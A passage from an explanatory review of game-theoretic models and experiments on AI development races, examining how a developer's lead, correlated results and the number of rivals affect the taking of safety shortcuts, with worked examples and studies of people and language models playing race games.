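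A lead can also help by giving the leader time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the most advanced AI has moved beyond what safety research can handle. The leader can therefore limit the danger by pausing until either safety research or the rival catches up, and a longer lead allows a longer pause.

Models with identical rivals cannot show how the size of a developer's lead affects safety shortcuts when a failure would harm everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two symmetric players that learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so neither starts with an advantage.

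These differences matter to a government that could help one side. Stafford and colleagues note that when a laggard is about to gamble, outsiders might reduce the danger by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either kind of help could backfire if the government misjudged how capable or hostile the laggard was. They suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective, and in their model it never increases the danger. Reducing enmity also works well in the formula of Armstrong and colleagues when leads are short, because halving enmity raises the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. It also doesn't require anyone to decide who should be in front.

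## Races with more than two developers

Suppose a third developer, Cedar, joins the race for the December contract and starts level with Birch, three weeks behind Alder. The shortcut has no mean advantage (m = 0), and the three developers' results are unrelated. To win, Alder must finish ahead of both rivals. Worked figures without a named source are again original calculations.

### A second laggard can make the leader gamble

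Birch and Cedar both take the shortcut, because neither can catch a safe leader by playing safe. If Alder plays safe, each laggard fails to overtake it 69 percent of the time, so Alder stays ahead of both with probability 0.69², or 47.8 percent. If Alder gambles too, it wins 48.3 percent of the time, slightly more than if it plays safe. Against Birch alone, gambling would have lowered Alder's chance of winning from 69 to 64 percent.

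If n laggards are tied with each other, a safe leader wins with probability Φ(d)ⁿ. If the leader gambles, its probability of winning is the average of Φ(d + x)ⁿ over its possible results x. The table gives both probabilities for leads of three weeks (d = 0.5) and six weeks (d = 1).

| Laggards | Three weeks ahead: safe | Three weeks ahead: shortcut | Six weeks ahead: safe | Six weeks ahead: shortcut | Lead above which safe is better |
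|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 63.8% | 84.1% | 76.0% | Any lead |
| 2 | 47.8% | 48.3% | 70.8% | 63.4% | 3.2 weeks |
| 3 | 33.1% | 39.3% | 59.6% | 55.2% | 4.8 weeks |
| 4 | 22.9% | 33.5% | 50.1% | 49.4% | 5.8 weeks |
| 5 | 15.8% | 29.3% | 42.2% | 44.9% | 6.6 weeks |

A leader six weeks ahead plays safe against up to four laggards and gambles against five.

Alder has to beat the best of its rivals' results. On average, the better of two shortcuts finishes 3.4 weeks ahead of a typical shortcut, and the best of five finishes 7.0 weeks ahead. A three-week lead over each of two rivals is therefore slightly too short to make Alder the favorite against the two together. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* proves the general result for three contestants. The better of the two laggards' results has a skewed distribution. The leader should take as much risk as it can if its lead is shorter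 than the most likely value of that result, and no risk if its lead is longer than the median. Between those values, the best choice switches from maximum risk to none at a single point, and the paper's numerical checks found no case where a moderate amount of risk was best.

Whether Alder gambles depends on how many rivals are close. If Cedar were ten weeks behind instead of three, Alder would win 66 percent of the time by playing safe and 60 percent by gambling, so it would go back to finishing its tests.

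A mean advantage raises the threshold further. With m = 0.1, where the shortcut saves about four days on average, Alder needs a two-week lead before it prefers to play safe against Birch alone, and a 4.8-week lead against Birch and Cedar.

Adding laggards also makes the leader harder to deter with a penalty. In the two-developer race with m = 0.1 and unrelated results, a penalty of 5 percent of the prize kept the leader from gambling at every lead. With three laggards, a leader three weeks ahead gains about six percentage points by gambling even when m is zero, and with five it gains 13, so the same penalty no longer deters it. Each laggard becomes easier to deter because it has a smaller chance of winning. As the only laggard, Birch would stop gambling only if the penalty reached 31 percent of the prize. If it were one of five laggards and everyone else gambled, gambling would raise its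 chance of winning by only 12 points.

### Laggards that share a method

These figures assume that each laggard's bet is independent of the others'. If Birch and Cedar use the same published training method and get identical results, either both overtake Alder or neither does. They then count as one rival, so Alder plays safe and wins 69 percent of the time, as it did before Cedar joined the race.

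This hurts the two laggards. They finish level, so if the customer tosses a coin between them whenever they beat Alder, each wins 15 percent of the time. If either switched to an unrelated method of the same quality, each would win 26 percent of the time. A laggard in a larger field therefore has two reasons to use a different method from the others, since it avoids sharing its good luck with the other laggards and becomes harder for the leader to copy. The second reason appears in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, where trailing funds gain nothing from bets on the whole market because the leading fund could match them, so in equilibrium they take only risks specific to themselves.

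Suppose Alder is three weeks ahead and the outcomes of taking the shortcut are partly correlated, with the same correlation ρ linking all three developers. Alder takes the shortcut if ρ is below about 0.11. Between 0.11 and one half it prefers to play safe, because the laggards' results are alike often enough to make them less of a threat, while Alder's own result does not yet follow theirs closely. At ρ = 0.25, it wins 51.0 percent of the time by playing safe and 50.6 percent by taking the shortcut. Above one half, Alder again does better by taking the shortcut when both laggards do, as it did with a single rival.

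The turning point is ρ = ½ for any number of laggards. At that value, Alder's gap to each laggard varies by the same amount whether or not Alder gambles, and the gaps to different laggards are equally correlated in both cases. Gambling therefore does not change Alder's chance of winning.

A leader that wants to copy a rival also has to decide which one. Cabral notes that in sailing, covering the boat behind works against a single rival, but with more boats the best strategy is "significantly more complicated". He suspects the same is true of research races with more than two players, but doesn't model them.

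In the three-developer example, suppose Birch and Cedar use unrelated methods and Alder can copy one of them exactly. If Alder copies Birch, Birch can never pass it but Cedar still can, and Alder wins 64 percent of the time. It would win 48 percent of the time by playing safe, and it would be certain to win by exactly copying a single rival. With three laggards on three different methods, copying one of them gives Alder a 48 percent chance of winning. If the laggards are at different distances, Alder should copy the closest one, because it is the most likely to pass.

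### How many developers win

The customer could also award more than one contract. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that taking more risk improves a contestant's chances when fewer than half of the contestants win. Contestants also improve their chances by making their results less like the others' when there are few winners, and more like the others' when there are many. If every contestant can adjust its risk, changing it in the recommended direction is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

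In a race between three developers, for example, all three start level and two take the shortcut. If there is one contract, the third developer can win by playing safe only if both rivals do worse than average, which happens 25 percent of the time. Taking the shortcut raises its chance to 33 percent. If there are two equal contracts, a safe developer wins nothing only if both rivals do better than average, so it wins a contract 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if it takes the shortcut.

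A head start complicates the result. Suppose the customer awards two equal contracts and Alder is again three weeks ahead of Birch and Cedar. Alder now plays safe, because this gives it a 90 percent chance of a contract, compared with 79 percent if it gambles. If one laggard gambles, the other still does slightly better by gambling too, with a 55 percent chance of a contract instead of 50 percent. But a penalty worth 5 percent of a contract outweighs that gain, and all three developers then finish their safety work. With a single contract, the same penalty would leave both laggards gambling.

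With three developers, awarding two equal contracts discourages safety shortcuts more than a smaller runner-up prize does. In the two-developer race, a runner-up prize had to be close to the first prize before it changed the laggard's behavior much. A second full contract gives two of the three developers something to protect and leaves only one with nothing. However, the customer has to pay for the second contract and may not need two suppliers.

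### What investment funds do

Mutual funds provide a lot of evidence about races with many contestants. New money flows disproportionately to the year's best performers, and researchers can measure each fund's risk from its daily returns. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* covers American equity funds from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly observations in 288 contests, each among funds of the same style in the same year.

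In the paper's model, funds of equal ability compete for a lead in the first period and for the prize in the second. With more than two funds, all of them take as much risk as they can in the first period, because only the fund in front at the halfway point can then protect a lead. The trailing funds continue at maximum risk, so only the leader ever changes its behavior. With two funds, any amount of risk in the first period is consistent with equilibrium.

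The paper defines the leading group as the top fifth of funds at the end of June. In the second half of the year, these funds reduced their annualized volatility by 0.42 percent relative to funds in the middle. Earlier researchers had also found that leading funds take less risk than trailing ones late in the year, but they interpreted this as trailing funds raising their risk. The size of the lead helps to show whether leading funds cut their risk or trailing funds raised theirs. A fund 10 percent ahead of the bottom of the leading group reduced its volatility by 6.31 percent, and leaders cut their risk more when less of the year was left.

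Trailing funds also reduced their risk, by 0.34 percent, although in the model they take as much as possible. The paper suggests that their managers may fear dismissal. Similarly, a developer with little chance of winning might still hold back if a bad failure would end its funding.

The evidence that leaders respond to the size of their lead is stronger than the evidence that laggards always gamble. All of it comes from contestants that can change their risk quickly and cheaply, for instance with futures contracts. A developer that has just pulled ahead by skipping tests cannot return to safe work as easily, because its current model already contains whatever flaws the tests would have caught.

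### How extra laggards add to a shared disaster

If a failure harms everyone, each additional developer is a possible source of disaster as well as a rival. Suppose each shortcut causes a disaster with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and Alder is three weeks ahead with m = 0. As before, a disaster cancels the contract and costs each developer D times the contract's value.

| Laggards, all gambling | Chance of disaster if Alder plays safe | Chance of disaster if Alder gambles | Alder gambles if D is below |
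|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | Never gambles |
| 2 | 19% | 27% | Never gambles |
| 3 | 27% | 34% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 34% | 41% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 41% | 47% | 1.05 |

Against two laggards, the half-point Alder could gain in the contest is not worth the added danger, even if it would lose only the contract in a disaster. Against five laggards, Alder takes the shortcut even though it would lose twice the contract's value in a disaster. With more rivals, Alder gains more by gambling. It also adds less danger, because one of the others may cause a disaster anyway.

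A high enough D limits how many laggards take the shortcut. With D = 2 and five laggards, only three take it in equilibrium. A fourth would win the contract 19 percent of the time if no disaster occurred, which is too little to justify the added risk of disaster. The chance of a disaster rises from 10 percent with one laggard to 19 percent with two and 27 percent with three, then stays at 27 percent as more laggards join.

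As in the two-developer race, the severity of a disaster (D) no longer deters Alder if failures always coincide (φ = 1) and a rival gambles. Alder then takes the shortcut when it has a three-week lead over two laggards.

### More teams and a smaller gap at the top

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so extra teams affect the risk by putting pressure on the winner. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second-placed team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A third team weaker than the top two doesn't change the leader's safety, but adding teams usually brings the top two closer together. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five.

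The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5. A higher μ means capability matters more in the race relative to giving up safety.

| Teams | μ = 1, no team knows any capability | μ = 1, each knows its own | μ = 1, all are public | μ = 5, each knows its own | μ = 5, all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 1.6% | 14% |
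| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 17% | 38% |

When μ is 1, adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three cases. This is also true at μ = 5 when capabilities are public. If no team knows any capability, there is no danger at μ = 5 until there are more than ten teams.

The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then give up safety. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak, and the danger falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. But each team also expects stiffer competition in a larger field, so it gives up safety at higher levels of capability. With ten teams, this second effect is much stronger and the danger is 17 percent.

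Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, when changing the number of teams, it is usually most helpful to encourage teams to merge. Splitting a team in two would help only in unusual conditions, and only if the halves could forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### When two is the worst number

Polborn reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In his model, a single danger threshold applies to every developer, and the developer with the loosest restrictions determines whether anyone crosses it. A lone developer has no one to outdo, so it chooses tighter restrictions. Rivalry between two developers creates the danger, but adding a third can reduce it.

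Suppose N players are equally strict and one of them loosens its restrictions by 1 percent. Its strength in the contest rises by α percent, where α is the exponent that determines how decisive an advantage is. Its chance of winning was 1/N, and it goes up by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Multiplying by the value of winning, π, gives the benefit. If the change triggers a catastrophe, the player loses 1 for the catastrophe itself and also its expected prize, π/N. Dividing the benefit by this loss gives the pull towards recklessness:

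α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)).

The players can hold at a given level of restriction only if loosening it by another 1 percent would reduce the chance of survival by at least a certain percentage. That percentage is higher when the pull toward loosening is stronger, so the best outcome the players can reach then has looser restrictions.

The pull is stronger with two players than with three if

1/(2(2 + π)) > 2/(3(3 + π))

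9 + 3π > 8 + 4π

π < 1.

So two is the worst number of players only if they value winning less than they fear a catastrophe (π < 1). At π = 1, two and three are equally bad. In general, adding a player to a race of N increases the pull when π is greater than N² − N − 1, so three is the worst number for π between 1 and 5, and four is the worst for π between 5 and 11.

Polborn's example, in which the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, gives these lowest chances that the players can sustain:

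| Players | π = 0.1, α = 3 | π = 0.1, α = 30 | π = 2, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% | 43% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% | 44% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% | 41% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% | 31% |

Adding players to a race has two opposing effects on recklessness. A small advantage is less likely to decide a contest against many rivals, so recklessness is less rewarding. But each player also has a smaller expected prize to lose in a catastrophe, so recklessness puts less at risk. The second effect matters only when the prize is large compared with the catastrophe. In Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", so the main loss does not shrink as the number of players grows.

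Polborn regards a π below 1 as a mild assumption because a player with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and triggering the catastrophe, which he thinks almost everyone would refuse. This argument is persuasive for human extinction but less so for smaller shared disasters, such as a flaw that closes a market for a year. In the terms used for Alder and Birch, π equals 1/D, so it exceeds 1 whenever a developer would lose less from a disaster than the contract is worth.

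The result also assumes that the highest π stays fixed as the number of players grows. That is harder to accept, because a larger field is more likely to include a player who is unusually eager to win. The most eager player determines how much restraint is possible, so the effect of adding a player depends on that player's π. Two players with π = 0.1 and α = 3 can keep the chance of a catastrophe at 6.7 percent. Adding a third player like them lowers it to 6.1 percent, but adding one with π = 0.5 raises it to 22 percent.

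### Whether each developer adds its own danger

Polborn's players all face the same threshold, so their failures are perfectly correlated, and five equally strict players are no more likely to cross it than one. If five developers each ran an independent 4.5 percent risk, the chance that at least one would cause a disaster would be about one in five. This comparison holds the developers' choices fixed to isolate the effect of the common threshold, although developers facing independent risks would also choose differently.

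Gan makes the comparison within a single model, in which each AI laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In one version, each laboratory is a separate source of danger. The contest's pull on each laboratory then has the same form as Polborn's expression, where π is the prize relative to what a laboratory keeps if it merely survives. Gan sets π at 3, and the pull is strongest with three laboratories, as expected from the rule above. Each laboratory can therefore slow down as more join after the third. The total risk still rises with every laboratory added, from one up to five, because the extra source of danger outweighs the extra caution. Gan found this numerically and has not proved it for all cases.

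In the other version, the total danger when all laboratories move at a given speed does not depend on how many there are, so each contributes a smaller share when another joins. Each laboratory's speed then has less effect on the total, and each has one more rival to take the prize from.

| Racing laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
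| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

Because Gan's inputs describe a scenario, the direction of change is more informative than the percentages.

Each laboratory in Gan's model has its own computing power, so a new one adds to the total. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead study a fixed pool of resources divided among more firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each splits its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster when it does.

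Polborn is an author of both papers, whose conclusions differ because their assumptions differ. In his own model, imposing restrictions takes no resources, and only the loosest restrictions matter. In the joint model, safety takes resources that a firm could have spent on winning the race.

The joint model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, they can expect to gain from reaching AGI. An article about the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that a firm that stays out would suffer in a disaster anyway, so it might as well compete for the prize.

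Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. According to UChicago Harris, additional resources may make development safer in markets with few firms, because each firm can then increase both speed and safety. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make development less safe if regulators had already reduced the number of competitors.

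### When only the reckless developer pays

Having more developers in a race can encourage shortcuts even without a shared disaster. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study a population of developers that tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, but occasionally try another at random. Groups drawn from this population race to complete a set number of development steps. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The probability of this disaster is p if the developer never follows safety procedures. Developers that finish together share the prize.

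When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. If p is above 1 − 1/s, a population that always works safely does better as a whole than one that never does. But copying leads to safe work only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, unsafe work spreads although everyone would be better off without it.

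The 3 comes from adding what each strategy wins against the other to what it wins against itself. In a pair, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer wins nothing against an unsafe rival and half the prize against a safe one. The unsafe total is three times the safe total, before accounting for the gain in speed and the risk of disaster.

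In a group of three, an unsafe developer gets a whole prize, half of one or a third of one, depending on how many others are unsafe. A safe developer gets a third if all three are safe and otherwise nothing. The ratio is now 5.5 instead of 3. The same sum for larger groups gives these thresholds when s = 1.5:

| Developers in each race | Risk of disaster above which safe work spreads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
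| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |

The population would be better off working safely when the risk exceeds 33 percent, whatever the group's size, so the range of risks in which developers cut safety to their collective detriment widens as the group grows. Han and colleagues report the same pattern and explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins the race. A safe developer in a group of ten gets nothing unless the other nine are also safe.

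The effect of adding developers depends on how reliably the faster one wins. In short races in one model, an unsafe developer always finishes before a safe one, however many others take part. In Polborn's contest, a small advantage helps less when there are more competitors, because luck has more influence on the result.

Some developers in the model begin safely and then copy what their rivals did in the previous round. In a race of a few steps, this response comes too late, because the unsafe developer has already gained a decisive advantage. In a long race, earnings along the way matter more, and these conditional strategies help keep unsafe work rare even when monitoring is weak. Han and colleagues find that this holds for larger groups as well as pairs.

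### Whether restraint spreads

One developer's decision to slow down may also influence its rivals less when there are more of them. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the number of laboratories. When one of N equally fast laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a laboratory keeps by surviving. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three laboratories, eight times with four and 15 times with five. Below those values, the others speed up.

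Gan's standard case has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly 3, which puts it on the boundary. If one laboratory holds back slightly, the others do not change their speed. If it holds back more, the others also slow down, but only part of the way.

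## What people and language models do in race experiments

Nieken and Sliwka also ran their two-player contest in the laboratory, where people chose between the safe and the risky strategy. They report that subjects mostly behaved as the model predicts. This supports some of the model's predictions more strongly than others, because a simple rule of thumb can lead to some of the same choices. Worked figures without a named source are again original calculations.

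### Strategy or rule of thumb

When results are independent and the shortcut gives no advantage on average, the leader in the model plays safe and the laggard gambles. People could do the same without thinking about their rival, by following the rule of protecting a lead and taking chances when behind. This rule differs from the model only when results are closely correlated, because the model's leader then often copies the laggard's gamble.

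Detecting copying takes far fewer decisions than measuring how often it happens. With a three-week lead and m = 0, the model's leader never gambles at ρ = 0, but gambles 64 percent of the time at ρ = 0.9 and 50 percent at ρ = 1. If subjects followed these figures exactly, ten decisions at ρ = 0 and ten at ρ = 0.9 would reveal a statistically significant difference about nine times out of ten. Detecting the difference between 64 and 50 percent would take almost 200 decisions at each correlation to have even an 80 percent chance of success.

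Even a perfect match with the predicted 50 percent would not show that anyone chose at random, because the average would also be 50 percent if half of the leaders always gambled and the other half always played safe. A laggard that meets a new leader each time faces the same odds either way, but one that keeps meeting the same leader, as a company does, could learn that leader's habits and exploit them.

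### A repeated race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han studied a longer game, in which each participant ran a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and nobody knew in advance which round would be last.

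An unsafe move took a player half a step further than a safe one and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The player in front at the end won 100 points, shared between them if players tied. The winner, or each tied player, then faced a *setback draw* in which it could lose all its points. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner that had been unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept its points from the rounds, however often it had chosen unsafe development.

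Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main expectations, that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward.

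The data supported neither expectation. Participants often chose unsafe development at both levels of risk, and the two groups hardly differed. The payoffs may explain this. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always play safe | Both always play unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival that always plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
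| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent makes constant unsafe play much worse but barely changes the reward for getting slightly ahead. One unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize from a rival that always plays safe. Participants who thought mainly about getting slightly ahead therefore had almost the same incentive in both groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent later, after the first participants had behaved differently from their original model. Average unsafe play in this group differed from that in the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression estimates imply that it was higher, as one would expect, although one figure caption states the opposite.

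### When the rival has just played unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their registered hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns in the data. The most consistent was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Exploratory findings like this are less secure because researchers can test many patterns, and some will appear by chance.

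The fullest regression estimates this effect at 0.607 in log-odds (p = 0.002), enough to raise a participant's chance of choosing unsafe development from 50 to 65 percent. This estimate applies to participants whose own last move was safe and whose position was average. If their own last move was also unsafe, the increase is from 50 to 73 percent, but the evidence for the additional increase is weak.

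The registered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe overall than others, gives a smaller estimate of 0.282, equivalent to an increase from 50 to 57 percent. This estimate is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect pairs in which both members were inclined to play unsafe from the start.

Players may respond to their rival's last move for several reasons. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that playing safe puts a player at a disadvantage once the rival is gaining speed. They also compare the pattern with tit for tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move. Leaders may also copy laggards to protect their lead. Progress is certain in this game, so if both players choose unsafe development, the gap between them stays the same, as it does with perfectly correlated results.

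If players copied their rivals mainly to protect a lead, leaders should copy more than laggards do. The estimate points that way but is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The game also gave every player the same certain gain from an unsafe move, so it cannot show whether leaders would copy less if the results of different players' shortcuts were unrelated.

### When being ahead makes people safer

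According to the paper's abstract, being ahead reduces unsafe play and falling behind increases it. In the regression, however, the effect of being ahead depends on the participant's own last move. If both players' last moves were safe, being one step further ahead lowers the log odds of an unsafe move by 0.296. If only the participant's last move was unsafe, this effect shifts by +0.466, so being one step further ahead raises the log odds by 0.170.

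The next table applies the estimates to a participant who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development.

| Participant's last move | Rival's last move | Chance of an unsafe move when one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

A lead therefore appears to clearly reduce unsafe play only after both players have played safe. Even that result is statistically fragile, because its p-value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the participant's first-round move. In a simpler regression that averages over the players' last moves, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but that estimate is not significant.

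The rules make these results hard to interpret. Everyone moves at least one step per round, so a player can get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than its rival. A lead of one step means exactly two more unsafe moves. People who prefer unsafe development therefore tend to end up in front, and that preference may also lead them to keep choosing it. This could explain why winners played unsafe more often than losers on average. A participant's position also partly reflects their habits, whereas Alder had its three-week head start before it made any choice.

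A second complication is that losers don't face the setback draw. Suppose a player has made one unsafe move in a nine-round race and is certain to beat a rival that always plays safe. A second unsafe move would lower its expected score by 9.9 points at a maximum risk of 90 percent and by 6.1 points at 60 percent, but raise it by 0.1 points at 10 percent. A player certain to lose gains 1.4 points from every unsafe move, whatever the maximum risk.

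Losers in this experiment are exempt from the setback draw, just as Birch would pay the fine only if it won the contract. A laggard may therefore choose unsafe development because it still hopes to catch up or because it has given up and wants the extra points. If losers faced the draw too, laggards without hope would have a reason to play safe, and any remaining unsafe play by laggards would be better evidence that people gamble to catch up.

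Fernández Domingos and Han also simulate a population whose members tend to copy successful strategies. Each member always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or starts with one of the two and then repeats the rival's last move. If members reliably copy whatever earns more, always playing unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. Starting unsafe and then repeating the rival's moves does best at 60 percent, and starting safe and then repeating them does best at 90 percent.

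The simulation fits the experiment best when payoffs have little influence on which strategies people copy. At the best-fitting setting, a simulated player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it only 62 percent of the time. The simulation shows that conditional strategies can produce the observed averages, but it gives little support to the idea that participants arrived at those strategies by calculation. The regressions also leave most of the variation between individual choices unexplained.

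Players in this experiment always had a rival, so the results don't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. A comparison group working alone towards the same prize would help measure this.

### Language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han also contributed to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The study put seven models into the two-player race and also tested versions with three, four and five players. Researchers sometimes use language models in place of human participants because a model can play thousands of rounds cheaply. But a model can return a valid choice without having followed the game.

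Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the race before interpreting their choices. They asked 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs, the current state of the race and its final score. In such a race, a player that has made one safe move and two unsafe ones has advanced four steps. If it wins an eight-round race with two unsafe moves and a maximum risk of 60 percent, its chance of a setback is 15 percent. A model that miscounts its steps may believe it is behind when it is ahead, so its choice is weak evidence of how leaders behave.

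Some models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change what they did later, and so could changing the answer format while keeping the same rules. Participants in the human experiment had to pass a comprehension test, which screened out people who misunderstood the rules, but those who passed could still have miscounted as they played.

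Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play sometimes reacted differently to risk, to a rival's last move and to their own position. For example, two models can choose unsafe development equally often even if one does so mainly after its rival has and the other does so regardless. As the paper's title suggests, human participants varied more, while the models tended towards extreme strategies. A similar average is therefore a poor reason to treat a model as a substitute for people.

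In the races with three to five players, the link between rank and unsafe play depended on the model and on its *persona*, a sentence in the instructions that described the company's executive. One set of personas varied the executive's appetite for risk. Another varied whether the executive believed that rival firms did better through mutual restraint or gained only at each other's expense. In these races, a trailing player's unsafe move may be due as much to its persona as to being behind.

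Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. From the payoffs alone, we would expect a rise if a player maximized its points against rivals that always played safe. The table compares expected points in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

| Players | All always play safe | One player makes a single unsafe move | That player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 103 | 44 |
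| 3 | 36 | 97 | 61 |
| 4 | 25 | 95 | 70 |
| 5 | 18 | 93 | 75 |

The gain grows because more players would otherwise share the prize. The models did not follow this incentive consistently. They may have expected rivals to play unsafe, miscalculated the payoffs or responded mainly to the wording of their instructions.

The number of players also affects the payoff in each round. When everyone plays safe, each player earns one point a round in a race of two, a third of a point in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a race of five. Differences between group sizes may therefore come from the lower payoffs as well as the extra rivals.

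These races also do not test whether a second laggard can make a leader gamble. That effect depends on luck, but an unsafe move in this game always adds one and a half steps, so adding competitors does not make an unusually good result more likely.

### More contestants and fewer winners

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on how the number of competitors affects risk-taking. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was always to take no risk. Participants took risks anyway, and they took more when there were more contestants. Since adding contestants did not change the best strategy, participants cannot have taken more risk because they calculated the odds correctly.

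The previous winner's choice also influenced the other contestants. Eriksen and Kvaloy had expected a similar effect, because people often judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and a bold winner is easier to remember than the people who took the same risk and lost. A company that sees a rival succeed after skipping tests could likewise overestimate its own chances of winning that way, even if most companies that skip tests fall behind.

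Another possible explanation is that participants in the two-player race copied a rival's unsafe move because they saw its benefits first. They saw at once that the rival had moved further and earned more, but the setback draw came only at the end. An experiment could test this by holding a small setback draw after each round and comparing how often people copy.

In *Risk-taking in tournaments*, Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) varied the share of contestants that won a prize, and participants took more risk when a smaller share won. This agrees in direction with the theory that taking more risk helps a contestant when fewer than half win. But the study also examined whether people in tournaments rely on simplified decision rules, and a rule such as "take more risk when winning is harder" would produce the same pattern. In either case, a customer that wants to discourage shortcuts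 should benefit from awarding more contracts.

### Leaders and laggards in sport and finance

Professional competitions have higher stakes and more experienced participants than laboratory games. But they are limited as evidence because researchers rarely control who is ahead. A team may lead because it is better, and a better team may choose different tactics whether or not it is ahead.

Two-game soccer ties offer a way around this problem. Chance decides which team plays at home first, and that team is more likely to lead after the first game. In *Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach used this random order to test whether taking the lead makes a team perform better because the prize is closer. After accounting for late risk-taking by the team behind, they found no evidence of this *leading effect*.

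The result bears indirectly on the models. If leaders worked harder as soon as they got ahead, a laggard's gambles would fail more often, and the basic model leaves out this effect. The soccer data show no sign of such extra effort, at least over two games. But leaders can protect themselves in other ways, and the later version of the study, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, adds the possibility that the leading team sabotages its opponent. Players in the race game can neither work harder nor sabotage each other, because they can only choose between safe and unsafe moves.

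*Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies weightlifting, where athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so the risk they choose is visible even if the lift fails. The study found that athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those at the top and those further down took less.

This fits the idea that a close laggard gambles and a leader protects its position. The caution of athletes further down is closer to the version of the model in which a shortcut has a downside, which deters distant laggards first. It does not fit the simplest model, in which a laggard with nothing to lose gambles at any distance. A weightlifter in tenth place with no hope of a medal still has a reason to be careful, because a failed lift can be the difference between finishing ninth and eleventh.

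The leading mutual funds in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* were also cautious, and the trailing ones gambled less than the model predicts. The two settings suggest that laggards gamble mainly when they are close enough to win and have little else to lose.

### Separating the lead, the correlation and the number of rivals

The studies differ in which of the three variables they can isolate.

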